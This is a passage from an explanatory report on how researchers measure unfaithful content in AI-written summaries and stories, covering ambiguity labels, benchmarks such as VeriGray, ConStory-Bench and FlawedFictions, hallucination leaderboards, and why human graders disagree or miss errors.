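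The method detects subjective claims only moderately well. Claude's decisions to rewrite or leave a sentence matched the researchers' labels with a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on each of the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. Asking Claude directly whether a claim was objective, with some examples, scored 66% and did better than rewriting on another common measure. Readers also can't tell from a rewrite whether the original was wrong or merely arguable, because the model edits both.

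A summary that sticks this closely to the source can also be less helpful. Someone who wants to know what the abduction story is about may well find "aliens" more helpful than "strange figures".

### Ambiguity in meeting summaries

These problems also occur outside fiction. Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists check 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and marked 131 (17%) as ambiguous. They divide the causes into 16 types, in three main groups that turned out to be similar in size.

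One group consists of inferences that a reader can't trace directly to the source. One summary says a boy's parents jumped into a pit to save him, when the article says only that they rescued him from it. Another group involves problems of meaning, such as using "fishing boat" for what the article calls a converted trawler. The third and largest group consists of statements that have lost their context. One article reports good evidence that medical cannabis relieves chronic pain and some other conditions, but little or none that it helps with depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary mentions only the "limited or no convincing evidence", as though this applied to medical use in general.

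The cannabis example looks more like a serious distortion than a matter of interpretation. The label "ambiguous" can understate how wrong a summary is, and "unsupported" can overstate it.

The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.40. The final labels reached 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed and decided every case. So adding a third label to the usual two shifts some of the disagreement to which sentences should get the new label.

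Koupaee and colleagues recommend removing ambiguous sentences before scoring. When they did so, their automatic judges agreed more closely with the human labels in every set-up they tried. This makes comparisons between judges fairer, since no judge is marked wrong for choosing a defensible reading that differs from the human label. But it doesn't help people who use the summaries, because they still have to read the ambiguous sentences.

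Identifying ambiguous sentences would also be difficult to automate. The researchers asked a model 41 times whether a sentence was faithful and treated a nearly even split as a sign of ambiguity. This reached a balanced accuracy of just 52%, so inconsistent answers from a model are a poor guide to whether people would disagree. A debate method reached 71%. The researchers assigned copies of the model to argue opposite sides over several rounds, then asked the model whether there were sound arguments on both sides.

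### When the missing piece is outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a different reason graders disagree, which is that they know different things. According to the source article in one example, the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and got his sixth in 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A grader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will consider this fully supported, while one who doesn't will find nothing in the article about six Masters wins.

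The researchers answer this with labels defined by logic. Let D be the source document, E the facts about the world outside it, and s the summary sentence. D ⊨ s means D logically implies s, and ¬s means s is false. E excludes knowledge of the language, since every reader needs it to understand the document. The definitions assume that D and E don't contradict each other. The examples below are invented and use the Harwick news item.

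| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of everything in s | The library shut on Monday after a burst pipe. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D has no direct equivalent of some part of s | The pipe had burst by the end of Monday. |
| Out-dependent | D alone doesn't imply s, but D and E together do | Staff moved the books to the council's headquarters (if the council sits in the town hall). |
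| Fabricated | D doesn't contradict s, and even D and E together don't imply it | The council has set aside £200,000 (if it hasn't). |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The library closed on Friday. |
| Ambiguous | Different readings fall under different labels | The library closed after a pipe burst on Monday. |

The last example is ambiguous because Monday could be the day of the closure, which the item supports, or the day the pipe burst, which it doesn't mention. A seventh label covers sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to provide more information.

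Taken literally, these definitions make the sentence about water damage a fabrication unless an outside report confirms the damage, in which case it is out-dependent. A burst pipe above a room makes damage likely but doesn't logically guarantee it. A reasonable guess therefore gets the same label as the invented £200,000. In practice a grader might be more lenient, because the symbols don't determine what an ordinary English paragraph "implies".

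Ding and colleagues used these labels to build the VeriGray dataset from 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, with a second check of each one. When a document didn't directly support a sentence, they searched the web for evidence, and they had to cite a reliable page before labelling the sentence out-dependent. Others can check a cited page more easily than a grader's sense of what is common knowledge.

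### FaithBench's labels and the case against them

VeriGray's documents come from FaithBench, an earlier dataset that was also meant to go beyond two labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithBench as covering 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. FaithBench's creators picked articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, so its error rates don't represent summaries in general. Annotators labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if it was contradicted or unsupported, "benign" if the article lacked the information but general knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear.

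FaithBench also requires "benign" content to be acceptable or welcome to a reader, and defines "questionable" cases as those where the answer may depend on whom you ask. Ding and colleagues object that annotators can't apply such definitions consistently, and relabelled several sentences to show this.

In one FaithBench example, an article on a golf tournament reports five holes-in-one in a single day, which equalled a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas made two of them. A summary says that Villegas tied the record by scoring two. One of FaithBench's four annotators called this claim benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues correctly call it fabricated, because the record was for the total number scored in a day. Here, annotators used the softer labels for an error they hadn't worked out.

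Another of their corrections is less convincing. An article says Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all labeled the sentence unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabel it as ambiguous because it depends on what "its" refers to. But in the passage they quote, "its" most naturally means Turkey's, so the original label seems better. Even with rigorous definitions, graders can find ambiguity where most readers would see none.

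The two sets of labels also serve different purposes. "Benign" means that an addition is welcome, while "out-dependent" means only that outside evidence supports it. A true but irrelevant fact about Nicklaus would be out-dependent, but readers might not welcome it. A developer deciding which additions to discourage needs to know both whether they are supported and whether they are welcome.

### How well detectors find the errors

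Ding and colleagues tested automatic judges on VeriGray after removing the ambiguous, out-dependent and factless sentences. The remaining sentences should have been easier to judge. In the table, recall is the share of unfaithful sentences that a judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
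| GPT-5 with saved web pages | 84% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 71% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 65% | 68% |
| Lynx 70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations | 66% | 39% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 21% | 90% |

Even the best judge missed more than a quarter of the errors, and a quarter of the errors it reported were not errors. The test conditions also somewhat favored GPT-5. It was given web pages that the human annotators had saved as evidence, which nobody would have in ordinary use. The annotators had also rechecked labels after disagreements with five models, including GPT-5, so some of the final labels may have moved towards GPT-5's judgments.

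The judges were much worse at recognising grey-zone sentences. GPT-5 with web pages mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for faithful ones. It would tend to pass the sentence about Nicklaus and the Masters even though the article never mentions the six wins. The researchers suspect that models use their internal knowledge without detecting that they are doing so.

GPT-5 with web pages called more than 60% of the sentences explicitly supported, and the hallucination rate among them was under 4%. An editor could accept those sentences and spend the time checking the rest.

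### One set of summaries, several error rates

VeriGray's labels let readers count errors in the same summaries under stricter or looser definitions of an error. About 61% of the summary sentences are explicitly supported by the document and 13% are implicitly supported. Another 12% are fabricated, and about 3% contradict the document. About 9% are "out-dependent", meaning that checking them requires outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% are ambiguous.

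| What counts as an error | Share of sentences in error |
|---|---|
| Contradictions of the document | about 3% |
| Contradictions and fabrications | about 15% |
| The same, plus anything ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge | about 25% |
| Anything the document doesn't explicitly support | about 38% |

All four rules have a use. Someone who only wants to avoid being misled about an article might choose the second, and a lawyer who will quote the summary in court might prefer the last. But two researchers using different rules could report error rates of 15% and 38% for the same sentences, and neither would have made a mistake.

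The line can matter even more for a single model. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, one of the better results in the dataset and far below the 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. But another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, the joint highest share. The stricter rule counts these as errors too, which raises GPT-5's error rate to 22%, nearly four times as high. This may be because a model with more knowledge adds more of it to its summaries, though the researchers didn't test this.

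The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or whole summaries. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful and errors occur independently, then 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%, of five-sentence summaries contain at least one unfaithful sentence. At 22% per sentence, the figure is 71%. Independence is a fair approximation because Ding and colleagues found little sign that an unfaithful sentence makes the next one more likely to be unfaithful.

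Datasets also differ in how many summary sentences they label as uncertain. VeriGray puts about 10% of sentences in its two uncertain categories, while Koupaee and colleagues marked 17% of meeting-summary sentences as ambiguous. The two datasets use different texts and different definitions. VeriGray reserves "ambiguous" for cases with multiple readings, and labels most inferences "implicitly supported" if the document guarantees them and "fabricated" if nothing does.

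An error rate can also change because graders look harder, even if the definition of an error stays the same. In StorySumm's first round of labelling, three freelancers judged every sentence and found errors in 36.5% of the summaries. The 2024 team then read the summaries themselves and asked other freelancers to assess possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After the team reviewed and merged the results, the share rose to 62.5%. Some of the added errors were ones the first graders had simply overlooked. In one summary, a man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, but in the story it is his husband who insults her.

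However, at least one addition is debatable. In one story, a small terrier hears a girl say she will see him tomorrow and concludes that his name is Tomorrow. The researchers counted "a small terrier named Tomorrow" in a summary as an error, because readers can infer that this isn't his real name. Other readers might accept Tomorrow as his name.

Automatic methods differed even more on these summaries than people did. *STORYSUMM* reports that one method labeled 18% of them faithful and another labeled 97% faithful.

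### Error rates for recent models

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs the largest current test. In late 2025 it replaced its old leaderboard, on which the best models had become hard to tell apart, with one based on more than 7,700 articles. They include news, legal and medical texts, and technical manuals, some tens of thousands of words long. The prompt instructs models to use only the passage and includes the words "Do not infer." Under that rule, the sentence about Nicklaus's Masters wins and the water damage at Harwick are both errors.

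Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Among stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

Surprisingly, the more capable models rank behind a small, cheap one. Perhaps models that reason at length draw more inferences, even though the prompt forbids them. Their summaries would then contain more grey-zone claims, but not necessarily more falsehoods. Vectara's published results can't show whether this is true, because the score doesn't distinguish a sound inference from an invention.

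Another leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an automatic judge that sees human-labelled examples before it gives a verdict. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vectara's figures come from different texts and a different judge, so the two sets can't be combined into a single ranking.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. There seem to be no comparable summarisation rates for 2026 models.

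There also seems to be no like-for-like comparison between summaries and tasks with checkable answers. Comparing the rates above with the 21% of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong would be meaningless, because SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while a summary prompt supplies the facts. FaithJudge's leaderboard comes closest, since it covers question answering and write-ups of data as well as summaries. But it measures faithfulness to a supplied text in all three, and it uses a model to judge what counts as faithful.

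## Invention and contradiction in generated stories

Graders can check a summary against its source, but the closest thing a story has to a source is its own earlier text. If a lighthouse keeper's brother is dead in chapter one, later chapters have to be consistent with that or explain the change.

### What can go wrong in an invented text

A story can contradict earlier details. In one model-written story, Dorian's eyes are blue, but a few paragraphs later he and his twin have matching emerald eyes. A story can also break the rules of its world, as when one major spell exhausts a wizard in chapter two but Sarah easily casts three in chapter eight. Both examples come from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A story can also ignore the request, for instance by using a dry library when the user asked for a flooded one.

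A story can also get the real world wrong. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) gives an example from the film *Titanic*. Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, an artificial lake that dates from 1917, five years after the ship sank. Fiction may change facts freely, so this is a mistake only because the film otherwise relies on real history.

Sclar and colleagues define a continuity error using the philosopher David Lewis's account of truth in fiction. No Sherlock Holmes story mentions that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but readers can take it as true in the stories, because nothing suggests that Holmes's London has a different layout. Let F be everything the story establishes, φ one statement in it, and B the real-world beliefs that readers carry over. In simplified form, φ is a continuity error if

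(F without φ) together with B ⊨ ¬φ

That is, the rest of the story and the readers' background beliefs imply that φ is false. The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements is wrong, so calling Dorian's eyes blue is as much an error as calling them emerald. Readers can also disagree about what counts as an error, because B varies between them.

Even a well-known plot hole can be disputed. Sclar and colleagues list one from *Citizen Kane*, in which reporters investigate Kane's last word even though he died alone and nobody could have heard it. But the butler later says he heard it, so viewers who believe him will see no plot hole.

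### Telling a device from a mistake

Here are two invented passages from the lighthouse story:

> Chapter one: I have kept the light alone since my brother drowned.
>
> Chapter six: The telephone rang at nine. My brother asked if the lamp was lit, and I told him it was.

The two passages fit several readings. The model may have failed to account for the drowning, the keeper may be an unreliable narrator who is lying about the death or imagining the call, or this could be a ghost story.

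The rest of the story usually shows whether a contradiction is deliberate. If a visitor in chapter seven notices that someone cut the telephone wire years ago, the call was a device. If the brother comes to supper and the story continues as though he had never died, most readers would call it a mistake. If the story ends with the call, careful readers can defend either reading. They might assume that a published novelist intended the contradiction, since an editor would probably have caught a slip. They have less reason to assume this of a model that often makes such slips.

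Models have also struggled to recognise unreliable narrators. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on first-person accounts labelled by experts, and found the task very difficult for them. It covers three forms of unreliability, which roughly match three ideas in narrative theory: signs in the narrator's own account, conflicts with another account, and character types that readers know from other books.

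Characters can be wrong even when the narrator is reliable. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. The story is still consistent if Leo then looks in the drawer, because he believes the key is there. It would be an error for him to go straight to the book. A writing program that stores only the key's latest location can easily make this error.

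Automatic checks can also mistake a character's lie for an error in the story. One of Sclar and colleagues' test stories is a folk tale in which a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. The next year, a troll asks Halvor if he still has his big cat, and Halvor replies that she is under the stove and now has seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the reply as a possible error because the bear belonged to the traveller. It failed to identify the reply as a bluff to keep the trolls away.

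### Counting contradictions with ConStory-Bench

ConStory-Bench, the test that Li and colleagues built, is the largest of these attempts to count contradictions in model-written stories. Its 2,000 prompts ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and fall into four types:

- **Generation** (751 prompts) gives the model a minimal plot idea.
- **Continuation** (432) gives it an opening to carry on from.
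- **Expansion** (422) gives it a fairly complete outline to fill in.
- **Completion** (395) fixes the beginning and the end.

The researchers sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. The categories are timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. Subtypes include a character who forgets an ability that would solve the problem at hand, a journey that takes two different lengths of time, and a dropped plot thread.

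An automatic judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scans each story once per category for suspicious passages, then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it has to quote both passages, give their positions and explain the conflict. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
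|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long and far shorter than the prompts asked for. None of the 19 error subtypes covers ignoring the request, so the short length didn't count as an error. A second score partly corrects for this because it ranks the models on each prompt by story length relative to errors.

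Generation prompts, which constrain the model least, produced the highest error rate in 21 of the 33 systems tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an error rate of 0.67 on generation and 0.39 on continuation. These results fit the suspicion that models make more errors on open-ended tasks. But GPT-5 did worst on completion, where it had to reach a fixed ending, so a lack of constraints isn't the only source of difficulty.

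### How much the counts depend on the checker

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted ones. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, between 14% and 17% depending on which of the paper's figures is used. But they got through all 200 stories in two days at a dollar a story, so the comparison shows little about what a careful reader would find.

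If the checker also misses nearly half of the errors that models make unprompted, the true rates are well above those in the table. The released code lowers the reported rates further. Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that it counts how many error subtypes occur in a story, not how many contradictions. If five characters changed eye colour, the story would still score one error.

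In Wan and Chen's version of the test, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, against 0.11 for GPT-5 in the original by the same subtype count. Luna is the newer model and is unlikely to be nearly 50 times worse, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team elicited and judged the stories. Scores are therefore comparable only within one study.

The checker may also distort where errors seem to occur. Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster 40–60% of the way through stories. Their averages for individual subtypes are mostly a little earlier, with the original fact typically 20–24% of the way through and the contradiction at 34–49%. If the two statements fell at random points, the first would on average come a third of the way through and the second two-thirds, so the reported contradictions are surprisingly early.

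Models may make more contradictions early in a story, but the checker may also miss more of the late ones. Wan and Chen found that judges can't list every contradiction in a very long text. When a judge read entire stories by an early version of their system, the measured error rate fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar proportion again by 100,000, but they saw no sign that the writing had improved. They now have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

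### Planted plot holes and flawed retellings

Sclar and colleagues took the opposite approach and planted errors in stories by human authors. A model splits a story into three acts and picks a fact from the first act that matters moderately to the plot. It then rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts produces a story that should contradict itself.

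In Halvor's tale, the family lays out a feast for the trolls before leaving the house. In the altered version, the trolls arrive and look around, puzzled that they can't find their usual feast.

Some rewrites don't produce a real contradiction, so at least three people checked each one, and the researchers kept only those that a majority agreed had a real error. About 70% passed. The resulting test, FlawedFictions, has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A harder set has 200 stories averaging about 2,700 words.

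| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: found the right passages | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: found the right passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

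In the "right passages" columns, a model gets credit for an altered story only if it points to both the error and the passage that the error contradicts. For an original story, the correct answer is "no error". On short stories, the best model did as well as the students, who each judged a sample of the stories. On long stories, no model did much better than it would have by always answering "no error". These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

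The researchers then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in text by other models. A second copy of the model checked each reported hole, which reduced false alarms. They ran this detector on summaries of 200 fairy tales, each about 1,000 words long, and on modern retellings of the 207 original stories.

| | Originals flagged | Lowest rate for a model | Highest rate for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
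| Summaries | 31% | 45% (GPT-4o) | not given here |
| Modern retellings | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |

These figures include false alarms. On the planted holes, the same detector caught 63% of the altered stories, and the 14% of originals it flagged gives a rough false-alarm rate. If it works equally well on retellings, the true share with a plot hole is about

(share flagged − 0.14) / (0.63 − 0.14)

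That gives 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. The estimate is slightly too harsh because it treats every flagged original as a false alarm. People reviewed 37 problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had flagged in original stories and accepted eight as valid.

The summaries often went wrong by leaving something out. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary kept the sleep but omitted the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep. Each event in the summary happens in the tale, but together they no longer make sense. Sclar and colleagues call this a clear contradiction, though some readers would assume that the dragon woke up.

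The retellings instead broke the rules of their new settings. For example, a talking horse is normal in a fairy tale, but people in a modern town would react to one.

### Losing track, or choosing what sounds right

One explanation for such errors is that the model loses track of what it has written. Results from ConStory-Bench partly support this. Statements that contradict each other about geography are on average 31% of the story's length apart, and those about dates are 30% apart. But for switches in perspective, such as from "I" to "she", the average gap is only 5%, so forgetting a distant passage can't explain them.

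Better evidence comes from giving the model a record of the story. Wan and Chen had models write stories of about 10,000 words in several ways. Their structured record lists each character's current state, past events, and unresolved plot threads. The model updates it after every chapter and can also search and correct earlier chapters. The figures below are for all reported contradictions per 10,000 words.

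| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| By chapter, with a summary rewritten each time | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| By chapter, with the structured record | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| DOME, an older system that stores facts as a graph | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The structured record cut DeepSeek's errors by almost a third, as expected if losing track of the story is a major cause of errors. A plain summary worked just as well for GPT-5.6 Luna, and DOME made both models worse, so a record helps only if the model can use it. Part of the gain may also come from the ability to correct earlier chapters.

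Papers on other systems report larger improvements, some based on little data. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each scene against a record of the story before moving on. With GPT-5 and a target of 3,000 words, this lowered the error rate from 0.31 to 0.07. But the test used only 20 prompts, and the published averages imply that the checker's count fell from two errors to one, in stories that were also longer. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose error rate fell from 1.07 to 0.13.

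*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* tested a memory that keeps each character's beliefs separate from the facts, as Leo's search for the key requires. On 200 ConStory-Bench stories, it had 0.19 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.39 for the next-best memory system. The memory has several other new features, so the lower error rate may not be due to the separation of beliefs.

A second explanation is that models choose words that sound right at that point, even when they contradict something earlier in the story. A model might give a blue-eyed fantasy twin emerald eyes later on, because either color suits the character. Li, Guo and colleagues found that two small Qwen models were less certain of the next word in passages with errors. Their entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, was 12% and 19% higher in those passages than in the text as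 a whole.

The researchers' conclusion that models don't err unknowingly goes too far, because names, dates and colours are hard to predict even when they are correct, and they are also the details that a story can contradict. A fairer test would compare wrong details with correct details of the same kind. Another test would repeat the relevant fact just before the model writes the sentence. If the error disappeared, the model had probably lost track of the fact. Otherwise, the better explanation would be that the wrong detail fit the nearby text.

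### Whether factual training makes fiction predictable

Developers who want fewer hallucinations teach models to avoid doubtful statements, but fiction often depends on surprise and doubt. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) looks for signs of this tension. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and a collection by workshop writers, and compared each author's next sentence with the model's own. "Uncertainty" here means how unpredictable the words are to a model, not whether the writer doubts a fact.

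When each model scored both sentences, the human one was two to four times as surprising. Much of that gap arises because a model assigns higher probability to its own writing. When Sui had a separate model score the output of four of the models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising.

Another measure held up better. It asks how much the preceding story helps to predict each word:

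log P(word, given the story so far) − log P(word, without the story)

Both terms also depend on the earlier words in the sentence. On the *New Yorker* stories, the separate model gave human sentences an average score of 1.31 and the four models' sentences 1.73 to 1.93, which means the models' sentences followed more predictably from what came before. When each model scored its own text, this gap was about 25% wider for creative writing than for essays or news.

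Sui also found that the gap in surprise was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, in 9 of 11 model families. This is the main evidence that training makes fiction more predictable, but it doesn't establish that training against hallucination is the cause. The result relies on models scoring their own text, instruction tuning covers many things besides factual caution, and the untuned models already showed a gap of about two to one by the same method.

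Predictable prose can also be inconsistent. A model can write the expected next sentence and still give Dorian the wrong eyes.

### The case for letting models invent

Some people would object to calling a story's departures from expectation hallucinations. Sui draws on literary critics who argue that good fiction leaves gaps for readers to fill and sustains conflicting meanings. On this view, a model that resolves every doubt writes worse stories, and a checker that requires every statement to agree will score those stories higher.

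Contradictions needn't ruin a story either. Watson's war wound is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, and few readers mind. The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan distinguishes harmless plot holes like this one from those that damage the plot. As an example of the damaging kind, Sclar and colleagues cite Ryan on *Little Red Riding Hood*, which has remained popular even though the wolf could have eaten the girl when they first met.

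Sui's data only weakly support the idea that surprise improves writing. More surprising sentences got higher quality scores, but the correlations averaged about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model assigned those scores, and Sui didn't ask readers what they preferred. A reader who enjoys invention, such as wondering who telephoned the lighthouse, may still be annoyed when Dorian's eyes change colour for no reason.

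Sui proposes that training should penalise "destructive" ambiguity, such as an invented medical dose, and preserve the "constructive" kind, such as unresolved tension in a plot. But Sui concedes that measures of surprise can't reliably separate constructive ambiguity from text to which a model merely assigns a low probability. Similarly, ConStory-Bench doesn't separate deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending, from mistakes. Training could therefore reward the dead brother's telephone call for being surprising even if it was a mistake, or penalise it as a contradiction even if it was deliberate.

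## Why human graders disagree and miss errors

Developers who want fewer contradictions in stories or inventions in summaries usually start by paying people to mark the errors. Those people often disagree, and a split vote alone doesn't reveal why. In the Harwick news item, the books went to the town hall and the council expects repairs to take six weeks. Suppose a summary contains this sentence:

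> Staff moved 4,000 books to the city hall, and repairs to the water-damaged reading room should take six months.

One grader marks it supported and another marks it unsupported. This could happen for at least three reasons.

The graders may read the source differently. One accepts the water damage as an inference from the burst pipe, and the other doesn't. Researchers can test for this kind of ambiguity by showing both graders the passage and each other's reasons, then having them label the sentence again. If they still disagree and can both explain why, the claim is probably ambiguous.

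Graders may also disagree because one of them missed an error. A tired reader sees "six" in both the source and the summary and doesn't notice that weeks have become months. Pointing to the passage should settle the disagreement at once, but someone has to notice the error first. If both graders miss it, they agree, and the agreement figure goes up. To measure how often graders miss errors, researchers can plant some and count how many are caught. To find errors that everyone missed, they can search again more carefully, as StorySumm did.

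Graders may also notice the same error but disagree about how much it matters. For example, two graders may both notice "city hall" where the source has "town hall", but only one would reject the sentence for it. Asking them separately whether the source supports the wording and how much harm the mistake could do will reveal this disagreement. If they agree about the wording but not the harm, they need a clearer rule, and more time won't help.

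### One label for a whole summary

Many datasets have only one label per summary, which makes the reasons even harder to separate. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow that rule, because they suspected that graders pass a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported sentence scores 0, a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a mean score of 0.67. A grader who goes by overall impression might well call that summary faithful, but the strict rule uses the lowest sentence score and gives it 0.

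The datasets had no usable sentence labels, so the researchers had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence. They then compared the minimum and the mean with the existing label for the whole summary. If the models judged perfectly and graders were strict, the minimum would match the human label every time, for a correlation of 1. The mean would do a little worse. For summaries of M sentences, each supported with probability p independently of the others, its squared correlation with a strict grader's label is

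M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. So if the mean does at least as well as the minimum, either the human labels don't follow the strict rule or the models' judgments are too poor to use.

The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models. The last column comes from a manual review of up to 25 disputed summaries in each dataset.

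| Dataset | Correlation of minimum | Correlation of mean | Models for which the mean did better | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five models faulted | Flagged sentences that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

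The manual review is the most persuasive evidence. Of the 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, 61 contained real errors. One summary had a football team beating both Arsenal and West Brom when the article supported only the win over West Brom. Another included a line telling readers to click for more Manchester United news.

The evidence that graders take an average is weaker, because the two datasets with the clearest results are the least suited to testing this. Nobody graded HaluEval's summaries. HaluEval assumed that the summaries published with news articles were faithful and had ChatGPT write false ones to pair with them. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions, and 54% of the sentences the researchers sampled from it were fragments or too unclear to label. On the other two datasets, the mean did better for only three of five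 models, and the margin for Qwen3-32B was tiny.

Mistakes by the models could also produce this pattern. One false alarm turns a summary's minimum from 1 to 0 but only nudges its mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model could be wrong before this spoiled the test. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and the other two datasets had no limit that mattered. Every model's estimated error rate was below the limit. But each estimate came from only 25 summaries, and on AggreFact-CNN the 95% confidence intervals for all five models extend above the limit. (The paper's main text puts the intervals below it, but the appendix has the figures.)

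A small advantage for the mean doesn't rule out that graders were averaging. In the researchers' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, that advantage was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

A strict but careless grader can also produce the same result. Suppose that 10% of sentences are wrong, every summary has three sentences, and a grader overlooks 70% of errors but rejects any summary in which they notice one. The grader is more likely to notice an error in a summary that has several, so the labels partly track the number of errors. If the sentence judgments were perfect, the labels would have a correlation of 0.52 with the mean of those judgments and 0.51 with the minimum, even though this grader never averages anything. *Averaging Bias* therefore gives good evidence that whole-summary labels hide errors, but it can't establish whether graders excused those errors or never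 saw them.

### How hidden errors distort scores

Researchers usually rank automatic judges by how well they agree with human labels. If the human graders missed errors, a judge that catches those errors gets a lower score.

Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries have no errors, the other 20 each contain one false sentence, and human graders catch only ten of those 20. A perfect judge, which rejects all 20, agrees with the graders on 90 summaries, and so does a judge that approves everything. Their balanced accuracy against the graders' labels would be 94% and 50%, respectively. But the perfect judge would still lose points for rejecting the ten faulty summaries the graders missed, while a judge that missed the same ten would score 100%.

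A judge that agrees closely with human labels may be accurate, or it may be lenient in the same way as people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such labels may learn this leniency.

### What it costs to check a book

Checking every claim against the source would help, but it gets expensive when the source is long. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check summaries of 26 novels averaging about 121,000 tokens (roughly 90,000 words). Paying people to read the novels would have cost too much, so the team hired 14 freelancers who had already read them for pleasure. The researchers chose only books published in 2023 or 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

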